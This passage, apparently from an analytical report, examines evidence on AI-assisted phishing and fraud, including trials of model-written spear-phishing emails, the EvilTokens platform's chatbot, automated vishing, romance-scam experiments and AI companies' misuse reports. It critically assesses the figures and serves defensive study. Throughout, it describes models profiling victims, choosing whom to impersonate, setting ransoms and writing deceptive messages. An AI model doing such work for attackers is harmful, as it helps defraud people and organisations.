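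A larger problem is that most recipients of the generic emails had no public information linked to their address, and they may differ from colleagues who have a staff page and a list of publications. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 led to a click, or 5.9%. The click rate for the models' personalised emails was 1.8 times as high, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 2.5.

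That is the fairest estimate the experiment offers, but it does not isolate the effect of personalisation. The generic emails were about a password or a staff survey, while most of the personalised ones dealt with academic matters and came from different supposed senders, so some of the extra clicks may be due to the subject. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, gives "three times as effective" at the top and a factor of 2.4 further down. All of these multiples come from the same few hundred clicks.

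### More public information, fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues expected people with more public information about them to be easier to deceive. They sorted recipients into three groups by the length of the profile the model had written. Recipients with short profiles clicked on 12.7% of the automated personalised emails, those with medium profiles on 12.1%, and those with long profiles on 6.3%.

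The researchers attribute this to the models paraphrasing more when they had more material, which made the emails vaguer. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. The wording of long profiles did stray further from their source web pages, but the typical share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was nearly the same for long profiles (17%) as for the others (18%).

People with long profiles may also have differed from those with short ones. A well-known professor probably gets more invitations from strangers than a new administrator does, and may have learned to ignore them. General caution is a less likely explanation, because it should also have reduced clicks on the generic emails, and ten of 183 people in each group clicked on those. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference, though. Profile length is also a poor measure of quality, since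 a long profile may include facts about someone else with the same name.

A survey that used reliable details suggests the opposite. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working Americans for their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each participant simulated phishing emails at four levels of detail. With each added level, the average rating of how convincing the emails were rose by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so their choices about the link are stated intentions, like those in the survey by Kim and colleagues. Their comments described accurate details about their work as convincing and wrong or vague ones as suspicious. The two studies are compatible if extra information helps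 only when it is accurate and the model uses it well.

### Why the trials disagree about humans

The first trial ended in a tie and the human clearly won the second, but the trials tested different things. Heiding and colleagues compared individual emails written by a machine with a single email that experts had written for a whole group. The machine's emails could mention a person's own projects, and about 40% of the people who received them gave personalisation as a reason for trusting the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group. Czybik and colleagues ran the better test of writing skill, because they gave the human and the machine similar information and had both write individual emails.

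However, the Braunschweig researchers tested weaker models, which were small enough to run on one graphics card, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the leading commercial models of 2024. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few consenting people, so they regard their 10% as a lower bound. They also regard the human rate of 24% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. Nothing in the experiment supports this, because the human rate is only what one researcher achieved in seven minutes per email.

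The systems also started with different information, and Maroni's thesis shows how much that matters. Her system, like the one in Braunschweig, began with only an email address. On a test set of people with personal websites, it identified the right name in 51% of cases. The topic it chose fit the profile it had found 86% of the time but fit the actual person only half the time, because the profile often belonged to someone else. Giving the system each person's affiliation and field would have prevented many of these errors.

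Recruitment affects overall click rates more than it affects how the emails rank. The volunteers in the first trial had agreed to receive targeted emails, so an unexpected message about their research was roughly what they had signed up for. The staff in Braunschweig had just received a warning about a phishing exercise, with training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious. Even the crude control email got clicks from 12% of the volunteers, three times the rate for generic emails in Braunschweig, so the 54% rate is weak evidence of how often people would click in an ordinary workplace.

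Neither trial settles whether a leading model matches a skilled human who has the same information and writes to each person individually. Answering this would require a trial with the second team's design, a stronger model and several human writers.

### Later models and fully agentic systems

Heiding and colleagues see rapid progress since their earlier trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which used GPT-4. Maroni reports that trial's click rates as 30–44% for emails by GPT-4, 69–79% for emails that followed a human-designed method and 19–28% for generic ones. A year later, machine-written emails matched human-made ones, but the gap closed about as much because the human rate fell as because the machine rate rose. The two trials also used different participants and emails.

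A fall in the human rate matters even more in figures from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. According to Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025*, its AI agents now write more effective phishing emails than its human red teams, the specialists who simulate attacks. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported this as a 55% improvement in AI performance since 2023. The underlying rates appear in Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025):

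| | AI | Human red team |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% |

The AI's rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023. The 55% figure is the sum of two relative differences, the 31% by which AI trailed the human teams in 2023 and the 24% by which it led them in 2025. Hoxhunt, which has a commercial interest in the threat, argues that the comparison between AI and humans matters more than the absolute rates. This is reasonable if recipients became more careful over those two years, because the humans' rate fell more than the AI's. It is less reasonable if the human teams changed or put in less effort.

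Maroni's thesis tested a fully agentic system. Starting from an email address, several cooperating agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced a finished message without human involvement. Eight of the 28 students who received a personalised email clicked (29%), compared with one of the 28 who were sent a generic email.

The gap is probably too large to be chance, but Maroni did not assign the students at random. The personalised group had volunteered through a form that lecturers in cybersecurity and machine learning passed on. The generic group came from a list supplied by the university's IT department, and its emails went out about three weeks later. The volunteers knew something was coming, which may have made them more alert or more willing to open the email. The trial also had no group that received personalised emails written by a human, so it cannot show whether an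 agentic system matches a human writer.

Maroni's most interesting results concern errors in the emails. Seven of the 14 students whose email had a relevant topic clicked, compared with one of the 14 whose topic was irrelevant or generic. None of the five students addressed by the wrong name clicked, and Maroni concludes that an email needs the right name to succeed. Five people are too few to support that conclusion, because even if the wrong name made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance that none of them would click. Two students wrote back to correct a mistake, one about the name and one about a supposed interest. An attacker might welcome such a reply because it opens a conversation.

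Most of these participants studied or worked at universities. Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested emails written by five chatbots on 108 older Americans who had agreed to receive them, and about 11% clicked (Carrier Management, 2025). Only five of the nine emails drew any clicks. Around a dozen people clicked in total, too few to rank the chatbots, and the test had no human-written emails for comparison. It does show that ordinary chatbot text can get people outside universities to click.

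None of these trials used a model released in 2026. Newer models write better and search more reliably, so they are unlikely to do worse, but nobody has yet measured how much better they do.

### What a click leaves out

After clicking, the recipient still has to enter a password, open a file or send money before the attack causes a loss, and the trials stopped before that point. With the conversion rates that Heiding and colleagues borrowed from marketing, an attacker would need from 13 to 167 clicks for one payoff. That range is wider than any difference the trials found between human-written and machine-written messages.

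Security software opens links to check them, so some clicks don't come from people. Maroni identified three such visits in her personalised group and left them out. Counting them could have raised the rate from 29% to as much as 39%. People also click for reasons other than belief, such as curiosity. Czybik and colleagues asked everyone who clicked to explain why in a short survey, but only 19 of 498 completed it.

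An email without a click is equally ambiguous, because the recipient may have recognised the deception or may have been on holiday. The difference matters because an organisation can warn others when someone reports a suspicious email. The trials by Heiding and by Czybik give no reporting rates. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants who did not intend to click chose to report less often and delete more often as the emails became more detailed. If people behave the same way at work, personalisation makes organisations less likely to learn of an attack in time to warn others, an effect that click rates do not measure.

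The published rates also describe emails that reached an inbox. Heiding and colleagues dropped messages that mail filters had blocked in their pilot tests, and the university in Braunschweig set its filter to let the exercise through. Both teams did this to study how people respond, but a criminal campaign would lose some of its messages to filters. Each trial sent a single message, while an attacker can follow up, answer questions and change the story.

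### Deceiving people for research

Participants who know that an email is fake cannot show how well it deceives, so researchers have to withhold some information from them. The three teams that sent emails to students and staff chose different compromises.

Heiding and colleagues obtained participants' consent but concealed the study's real purpose. A university ethics board approved the deception, and participants later received a full explanation and advice on protecting themselves. The researchers note that no participant complained and several thanked them. This is reassuring, though participants who were embarrassed about clicking may have chosen not to complain.

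The staff in Braunschweig did not consent and could not opt out, because the training was mandatory. Neither institution had an American-style ethics board, so the data protection officers, the university's administration and its elected staff council approved the plan instead. A person read every email before it went out, and the team removed four. The researchers argue that the added risk was minimal, since the staff would have received generic phishing emails anyway. But the training would not normally have involved searching the web for thousands of employees and writing profiles of them.

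Czybik and colleagues also could not let people withdraw afterwards, because removing someone's result would have required recording who clicked. The staff council had insisted on anonymity so that no employer could punish an employee for clicking. The researchers describe this as a conflict between two ethical aims and say that others should not treat their solution as a template.

Maroni asked for consent only from the students whose data her system would process. This respected their privacy, but she could not assign people to groups at random because those who had never filled in the form could not be put in the personalised group. She also told those who clicked that they could request a report on what the system had found about them, and two did.

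Other researchers chose not to send any messages. For Francia and colleagues, a live test would have meant using the names of real colleagues and projects in messages to real workplaces, which could have harmed people who had never heard of the study. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also used participants who rated emails instead of receiving them, because a live test raised ethical problems. Unlike the study by Kim and colleagues, it included harmless emails for comparison.

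## Advice drawn from stolen mailboxes and live conversations

Each trial of machine-written email sent one message and ended at the click. A criminal who gets a click or a reply must then decide, for example, whom to approach next, whom to impersonate or what to answer. Language models now help with those decisions too. The main difference from writing a phishing email, which is finished before the target sees anything, is that the model gives this guidance during the attack, using information the attack has produced.

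### How guidance works

The attacker gives the model new material, such as the contents of a hijacked mailbox or the target's latest reply. The model picks out what matters and recommends a step. The attacker decides whether to take it, then gives the model the result. Call centres use legitimate software of this kind, which follows a customer's call and suggests answers to the employee.

A model that works from stolen material avoids many of the errors found in profiles built from public pages. A hijacked mailbox belongs to a known person and is up to date. It also shows whom that person writes to and about what, which few public pages do.

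Attackers who cannot read a company's real correspondence may invent an exchange instead of using a real one, as in a campaign from early August 2026. They sent more than a million emails in which supposed executives told accounts departments to make payments of nearly $50,000. According to Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, Microsoft's researchers found signs that AI had helped with the emails, which included a fabricated exchange between the executive and a software supplier.

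A person still runs most AI-assisted attacks. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) describes criminals and state-backed groups using AI to research faster, write better messages and sort stolen data, typically with a human in charge. Guidance suits this arrangement because the person who acts on it still makes the final decision and bears the risk of arrest.

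### What EvilTokens sold

The best-documented example is EvilTokens, a phishing-as-a-service platform that launched in February 2026. Such platforms rent phishing toolkits to criminals, with hosting and support. Customers used EvilTokens for business email compromise, fraud that uses a hijacked or imitated business mailbox to redirect payments. They paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month after that, according to *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026). The fees covered ready-made phishing pages, a dashboard, customer support and a chatbot that analysed the mailboxes they had broken into.

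In Microsoft's announcement of the takedown, Steven Masada, who runs the company's Digital Crimes Unit, said the chatbot summarised and translated emails, worked out who did what in the organisation, and looked for trusted relationships and people with authority over payments. It then recommended whom to target and whom to impersonate, and could draft the message. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) quotes Masada as writing that "AI was not simply helping attackers write more convincing messages."

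The chatbot therefore provided, as advice, the judgement that Dana had thought only a human could supply. The customer could read the same mailbox, reject the suggestion or ask again, so a wrong recommendation mattered little. It is not known how often the recommendations were right.

The French security company Sekoia analysed the platform in the spring, and the second part of its analysis, *EvilTokens* (2026), published on 7 April, covered the fraud that followed a break-in. According to Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365*, Sekoia found that Llama models hosted by Groq scored the financial exposure of each mailbox and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini translated the emails. The system produced three fraud scenarios per mailbox. These findings describe the platform in spring, and it may have changed before September. Microsoft confirmed only that EvilTokens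 used several models. It named OpenAI as an important partner in the takedown and declined to identify the other AI services involved.

Neither model that Talos names was close to the state of the art in 2026. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model from 2024. Working out from a mailbox who approves invoices mostly takes reading, and evidently doesn't require a leading model. EvilTokens rented Llama from a hosting company, which can close a customer's account. Because Llama is open-weight, the operators could have moved it to their own machines, though this would have taken some money and effort.

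### What the token theft did and what the AI did

EvilTokens takes its name from session tokens, the digital credentials that let a user stay signed in without entering the password again. One of the platform's most popular features abused a sign-in method that Microsoft provides for devices such as smart TVs and printers. The victim typed a code into a sign-in page and unknowingly approved the attacker's session instead of a device. The attacker never needed the password, multi-factor authentication did not prevent the attack, and the attacker could keep access even after the victim changed the password.

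Stealing tokens this way does not require a language model, and criminals did it before EvilTokens. AI did play some part in the break-ins, because the platform included an assistant for tailoring the phishing emails. Talos notes that in April Microsoft reported a much higher success rate than in earlier attacks of this type. However, EvilTokens also differed from its predecessors in ways unrelated to AI, so the higher rate does not show how much the tailored emails contributed.

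The AI made a clearer difference after the break-in. Microsoft says that criminals used to need days or weeks to search a mailbox for fraud opportunities, and that EvilTokens largely automated this within minutes. In a podcast by Microsoft (2026), the security researcher Jamie Levy likewise said that getting from a captured token to a drafted fraud email took minutes. The criminals still had to turn that draft into a payment. Both statements are about speed, and neither shows whether the chatbot found better opportunities than an experienced fraudster would have found by hand.

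Some of the advice may not have come from a model. Morag (2026), in *What is EvilTokens?*, attributes the platform's analysis to its operators' experience as well as to AI. An experienced criminal knows what to look for in a mailbox and could write instructions once for every customer. The model would then apply them to thousands of mailboxes. If the platform worked this way, its main effect was to give beginners the judgement of a few experienced fraudsters.

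The published numbers also measure theft more than the value of the advice. Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 hijacked inboxes, or roughly 12 for each of its approximately 1,000 users over seven months. Reading a mailbox by hand takes days or weeks, so one person could have read a dozen in that time, though perhaps not before the victims noticed. A few heavy users probably hijacked far more than the average, and the time saved would matter far more to them. For some customers, translation may have mattered more than speed, because it let them work through mailboxes in languages they couldn't read. SpyCloud, which helped with the investigation, found compromised email domains in 79 countries.

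Most of the evidence about the chatbot comes from Microsoft, whose announcement emphasized the AI. The headline, listed on Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit*, calls EvilTokens "The AI Chatbot Built for Cybercrime". Microsoft may well be right about the chatbot's importance, but it also has a reason to prefer that emphasis, because the criminals got in through Microsoft's own sign-in system. The chatbot could read mailboxes only because of the stolen tokens. Those tokens would have given customers the same access without the chatbot, and some customers would have known what to do with it.

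### How much money was involved

| What was counted | Figure | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked inboxes | more than 12,000 | Microsoft |
| Organisations affected | more than 10,000 | Microsoft |
| Criminal users | about 1,000 | Microsoft |
| Payments to the platform, to June 2026 | about $1.1 million | Coinbase |
| Reported losses, from 13 complaints | about $1.7 million | Microsoft, using complaints to the FBI |

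The victims were mostly in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, India and France. They included estate agents, banks and healthcare providers (Roberts, 2026, *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind ‘EvilTokens’*).

The loss figure is a minimum. Microsoft says it cannot estimate the total because many victims never report a fraud and investigators cannot tie every report to a particular service. Multiplying the 13 complaints' average loss of about $131,000 by 12,000 inboxes would not give a reasonable estimate either, because many break-ins presumably led to no payment and people are more likely to report a large loss than a small one.

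Customers' spending gives a rough check on whether $1.7 million could be the whole loss. Spread over 1,000 users, that loss comes to $1,700 each, barely more than the joining fee. Either the true losses were much higher or most customers lost money on their subscriptions, and both could be true. A few successes would be enough to keep a service like this attractive even if most customers lost money. A single fraud of $131,000 would cover six months of fees, about $4,500 each, for 29 customers.

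The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced more than 1,000 deposits from over 700 addresses. The deposits averaged about $1,600 per address, which suggests that many customers paid to join and did not stay long. Addresses are an unreliable way to count customers, though, because one customer can pay from several. Coinbase's figures also stop in June, three months before the takedown, so they can't be compared directly with Microsoft's user count, which covers a different period.

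### The takedown

Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a non-profit organisation for security in the health sector, sued in a US federal court. Under a court order of 15 September 2026, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites that the service ran on. They also disabled a larger number of supporting domains, but press reports of 22 September differ on how many. Kapko reports "more than 175", while Greig reports 150 in addition to the 50 seized sites. The figures would be consistent if Kapko's were a minimum for all the domains, including the seized sites, but he applies it only to the supporting infrastructure. These reports don't support a figure more exact than a range of 150 to 200.

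Microsoft gave the Metropolitan Police information about the administrators in August. On 18 September officers searched two addresses in the London area and arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering. They seized the men's devices and released the men on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft alleges that the two men operated the platform, and in its court filings it describes five more people, not yet identified, as support staff and users.

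That leaves most of the roughly 1,000 customers at large, although the investigators passed information about some of them to the police. The customers also keep whatever they copied from the mailboxes, and a list of who approves payments stays useful after the website that produced it is gone. Masada expects others to copy the business model. The developers used AI to write much of the platform's code, which suggests that a successor would not need a large team.

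### Anthropic's cases from 2025

Criminals had tried using general-purpose models to interpret stolen data before EvilTokens sold this as a subscription. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes several people who used the company's model, Claude, for this purpose. One was a Russian-speaking criminal who had Claude sort through the output of information-stealing malware, which copies saved passwords and browsing data from infected computers, and build profiles of the victims.

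The same report covers an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude to break in and steal data, then had it examine the victims' financial records to work out how much ransom to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Blackmail does not rely on deception, but Claude's advice was close to what EvilTokens later sold. In both cases, a model read private records and recommended how to make money from them.

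In Anthropic's other relevant case, a bot on a messaging app helped its users with live conversations in romance scams, in which a fraudster feigns affection and eventually asks for money. It wrote emotionally fluent replies, including for users who did not speak the victim's language well, and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model". The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. That figure is not very comparable with Microsoft's count for EvilTokens, which is a tenth as large, because trying a bot once takes a minute and EvilTokens cost $1,500 to join.

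These cases show that criminals were using a model for guidance by mid-2025. The model's own provider reported them, as Google did with its cases, so they have the same limits. The number of bot users doesn't show how many victims answered, how many paid, or whether the scammers would have done worse with a phrase book and a translation program.

### Automated phone calls

Experiments with volunteers can measure how victims respond. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested automated vishing (phishing by voice call) on 240 people. Their system, ViKing, made the calls without a human caller, using three kinds of publicly available software: one transcribed the person's speech, a language model decided what to say next, and another program spoke the reply aloud.

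The volunteers played employees of an invented company and held invented information, some of it confidential. The researchers divided them into groups that received either no warning about such calls or warnings that varied in explicitness. Overall, 52% gave away sensitive information. The rate was 77% with no warning and 33% with the strongest warning.

The gap between 77% and 33% is the most useful result because all the groups faced the same artificial situation. It shows that a warning shortly before the call helps a great deal, but that a third of people may still give in. The rates themselves are poor predictions for a real office. Volunteers lose nothing by giving away a made-up password, and may think they are supposed to play a helpful employee. Real employees have more at stake, but they are also busy and have usually had no recent warning.

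ViKing also shows how guidance turns into automation. Its language model chose what to say next, as a coach would, but the software acted on that choice immediately. A phone call leaves little time for a person to read and approve a suggestion, so attackers who want a model's help on the phone have a practical reason to let it speak. In email, a person can check each message with almost no delay.

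The experiment used technology from 2024. Speech models have since become faster and more natural, which removes the awkward pauses that could give an early system away. This probably makes such calls harder to recognise, but it does not necessarily mean that more people would disclose something. In a call about a password, the decisive question is whether the caller has any right to ask for it, even if the caller is human.

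### A week of conversation

In a romance scam, the fraudster may write to the victim for weeks before mentioning money, and criminal organisations employ large numbers of people, many of them trafficked, to do the writing. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from this industry for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* and estimate that 87% of the labour consists of standardised conversational tasks that a language model could take over. The insiders also reported that scam organisations already use such models widely.

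The researchers then compared a language model with human operators in week-long text conversations. The 22 participants did not know that some partners were machines. At the end, the partner made a harmless request that stood in for the scammer's demand. People complied with the model's request in 46% of cases and with the human's in 18%. They also reported trusting the model more.

With so few participants, the gap between 46% and 18% reflects only a handful of decisions. The finding on trust is statistically firmer (*p* = 0.007): a gap that large would be rare if people trusted both equally. Earning trust is also the more plausible strength for a model. A model replies promptly, keeps track of earlier messages and does not get bored, whereas a human operator may be handling several conversations at once.

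A harmless request after a week is very different from a request for someone's savings after two months. People have more reason to consult a friend or a bank when a large sum is involved, and a longer acquaintance creates more occasions for a contradiction or a demand to meet in person. But real scammers keep only the people who respond well, while researchers have to keep everyone they recruited. A low success rate can also be enough for a criminal if each conversation costs almost nothing.

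The organisations that run these scams may care less about how a model compares with humans than about labour costs. A model only as good as a coerced worker would let them hold many more conversations. It could also reduce the demand for trafficked labour, although the people already held in the compounds would not necessarily go free.

### Does skill at persuasion carry over to deception?

Studies of open persuasion are much larger than studies of fraud because researchers can run them without tricking anyone. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

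The donation result is more relevant to fraud. Participants in most persuasion experiments only report an opinion, whereas these people gave away money because of a conversation, as scam victims do. The human comparison was also demanding, since canvassers ask strangers for money for a living. The result is therefore good evidence that models can persuade people even when they have to pay.

Still, a donor and a fraud victim are judging different things. Someone who hears a case for a charity can weigh the reasons on their merits, whoever presents them. A bookkeeper who receives an email with a supplier's new bank details needs to know whether the supplier sent it. If she calls the number she has on file, how persuasive the email is no longer matters. A forceful argument can also arouse suspicion, which a fraudster must avoid.

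*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people, in which models persuaded mainly by packing their answers with facts and evidence. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. That is worrying for politics, but few invoice frauds depend on a dense argument, because a fraudulent invoice works best when nobody thinks about it.

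*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to testing deception. People took a quiz for money while a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer. The model was more successful than the human partners, whom the researchers paid to succeed, whether the answer was right or wrong. The experiment tested persuasion with false factual claims, but not whether a model can pass itself off as someone the target knows.

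Results on persuasion should therefore be most informative about romance and investment scams, where the victim knows what they are being asked to do and the fraudster has to talk them into it over many messages. They should be least informative about the kind of fraud that EvilTokens supported, where the chatbot's task was to find a payment that someone already expected to make and a sender whom that person already trusted, so very little persuasion was needed.

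## What is sold and how much attackers use it

Several competitors of EvilTokens advertised phishing services with built-in language models in 2026, but an advertisement doesn't show whether the model works or how many criminals use it. Security companies see attacks on their customers, and AI companies see what people ask their models to do, so both have better evidence, but the figures they publish are easy to misread.

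### Kits that advertise a model

Bluekit is a phishing kit that combines phishing pages, domain registration and a view of victims' sessions in one dashboard. *Meet Bluekit* (2026), by Varonis, the security company that found the kit, lists an AI assistant among its advertised features. According to daily.dev's summary of that research, *New Bluekit phishing service includes an AI assistant, 40 templates*, the assistant offers a choice of models that includes GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The first three are commercial. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but the company also runs them as a service, so the menu doesn't show whether the kit uses that service or a copy run elsewhere. Varonis found that the assistant was at an early stage and produced outlines of phishing campaigns, which the customer still had to turn into working ones.

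Athena StealthRoute helps customers prepare and manage phishing campaigns, and its "AI Studio" writes messages for a chosen pretext and audience. The platform leaves the theft of passwords and session tokens to other services. *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the security company Abnormal AI found about 89,700 messages with the platform's typical link pattern in the six months to 9 October. The messages reached around 2,280 organisations in the United States and Europe, an average of about 39 each. This is good evidence that criminals use the platform, but not that they use the AI Studio, because a message written by hand would contain the same kind of link. Maundrill does not name the model behind the studio.

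TheMailer writes and revises phishing emails, and customers run it on their own servers. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the kit's price as $6,000, four times what EvilTokens charged to join. The kit connects to six chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT. Those two run on their providers' computers, so the kit still depends on AI companies even though customers host it themselves.

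At least two of these three kits use commercial models, and EvilTokens combined a commercial model with an open-weight one. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found forum users still debating whether to use commercial models or run open ones themselves, and more advanced attackers combining the two. The Braunschweig experiment, which used small open-weight models, suggests that a phishing kit could work without commercial ones. A seller who lost access to Claude could switch to such a model and offer a somewhat worse product.

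### What rose by 1,380%

Press reports on EvilTokens often cite an increase of 1,380%. According to the headline of *Organised crime operating like a tech startup* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the group increased its "AI-enabled attacks" by that amount in 2026. This cannot be right, because EvilTokens launched in February 2026 and had no attacks in 2025 to compare with.

Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* (2026) reports a nearly 15-fold increase in device-code phishing from July to December 2025 to January to April 2026. EvilTokens used this technique to abuse Microsoft's sign-in for TVs and printers. Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, counted all device-code phishing, not only attacks that used EvilTokens. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) correctly describes the result as an increase in the technique. EvilTokens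 did not invent device-code phishing, since Microsoft had observed an earlier campaign in February 2025.

An increase of 1,380% means 14.8 times as many attacks, but the first period lasted six months and the second only four. The monthly rate rose by a factor of 14.8 if Huntress compared monthly averages, or about 22 (14.8 × 6/4) if it compared totals. Either is possible, because the company's public summary gives neither the counts nor the method.

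EvilTokens was also active for only part of the second period. Huntress saw the first alerts on 19 February. The main wave began on 2 March, lasted 16 days and affected 344 organisations in five countries. A second wave began on 13 April and used a different hosting company. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026) calls the two waves similar but does not firmly attribute the second to EvilTokens.

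According to IT Security Guru's *AI-Powered Phishing Attacks Surge 1,380% as Criminal Platforms Render MFA Obsolete* (2026), Huntress traced 57.5% of the device-code attacks to the two hosting companies. If that share applies to the same four months, 629 of the 1,480 attacks in the example came from elsewhere, which is still six times the total for the whole earlier period. EvilTokens customers may also have carried out some of these, but other kits offered the same technique. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026), a warning from Thailand's computer emergency response team, mentions at least 11 by April.

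Other counts of the same technique give very different multiples. ThaiCERT's warning reports a 37-fold rise. IT Security Guru mentions a tenfold rise, recorded jointly by Huntress and Microsoft, between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, although the article appeared on 24 June, before that half-year ended. All three figures could be correct, because they cover different periods and probably different sets of customers. When a count starts low, a single wave of attacks can also change the multiple a lot. A security company's count can grow because it has gained customers or become better at recognising an attack. The technique clearly became much more common, but none of these multiples is a reliable measure of how much.

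None of these counts measures AI use. Huntress counts a device-code attack the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email. It thinks models were involved because the sellers announced AI features and no two phishing messages were identical across the 344 organisations. The variation between messages is weaker evidence than it seems, because mail-merge software can also make every message different by inserting the recipient's name and company. Microsoft calls EvilTokens a key driver of large-scale device-code attacks, but attributes the campaign's higher success rate to automation, only some of which needs a language model.

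A percentage increase also does not show scale. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) estimates that Tycoon2FA, an older phishing kit, accounted for an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025. After an operation to disrupt it, the volume fell to 1.2 million in June 2026. Some of its customers may have moved to device-code kits. If so, part of the 1,380% increase reflects criminals changing tools rather than additional phishing.

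### 832 banned accounts

AI companies can see something closer to actual use. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to study, so these are not a random sample of banned accounts or of criminals.

The researchers summarised what each account had done, then matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. A typical account used Claude for 16 techniques.

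Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) highlights malware writing as the most common use, found in 560 of 832 accounts (67.3%). This figure is of little use for measuring social engineering. All the accounts had broken the cyber-related parts of Anthropic's usage policy, and the company's later reporting treats scams and fraud as a separate area, so a romance scammer who never wrote malware might not be in the data. The figure is also a share of accounts, so it doesn't measure how much of the malware worked or whether anyone used it.

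Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

| Part | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | how far the model and its interface could help with the harm |
| Impact | 30 | actual or potential consequences |

Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for riskier work, though they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

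"Medium or higher" also sounds more alarming than it is, because few accounts scored above medium. Anthropic gave a largely overlapping set of 793 accounts to the telecommunications company Verizon for its annual study of data breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the accounts in that set had a high or critical score. The increase must therefore come almost entirely from more accounts scoring medium rather than low.

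### The fall in phishing

Guru and colleagues also report "a 8.6% decrease" in phishing between the two halves of the year. This seems to be a relative change rather than a change in percentage points, because they describe a neighbouring figure as an increase in "occurrences" and use "percentage points" elsewhere, for the rise in risk scores. If so, for every 1,000 cases of phishing the team observed in the first half, it observed 914 in the second. A fall of 8.6 percentage points could be a much larger change, for example from 30% of accounts to 21.4%.

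The 8.6% fall in phishing is somewhat uncertain because the published analysis doesn't include the underlying counts or show whether the researchers adjusted for the number of accounts in each half-year. Without that adjustment, phishing per account fell by more than 8.6% if the second half included more accounts, and by less if it included fewer.

*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, takes the decrease as a sign that attackers have moved on to more important uses, but also notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. Phishing emails are among the easier things for a model to write, so criminals who once asked Claude for them may instead have switched to other models.

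Verizon found that phishing still made up 44% of the cases in which Claude's banned users sought AI help to gain initial access to an organisation, ahead of exploiting software flaws at 32%.

### What attackers did with Claude and Gemini in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. The fraud cases include a network of fake dating apps. The romance scammers Anthropic described a year earlier used a bot to write replies to victims. With a fake app, the fraudster also controls the place where the victim expects to meet people.

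A case closer to the toolkits that Dana tested involves a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. The group built automated workflows that prepared phishing campaigns, sent the emails and checked which ones succeeded. A person stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. The group used device-code phishing, as EvilTokens customers do, and stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. The workflows came close to the end-to-end automation that Dana did not find in any tool, although people still chose the targets.

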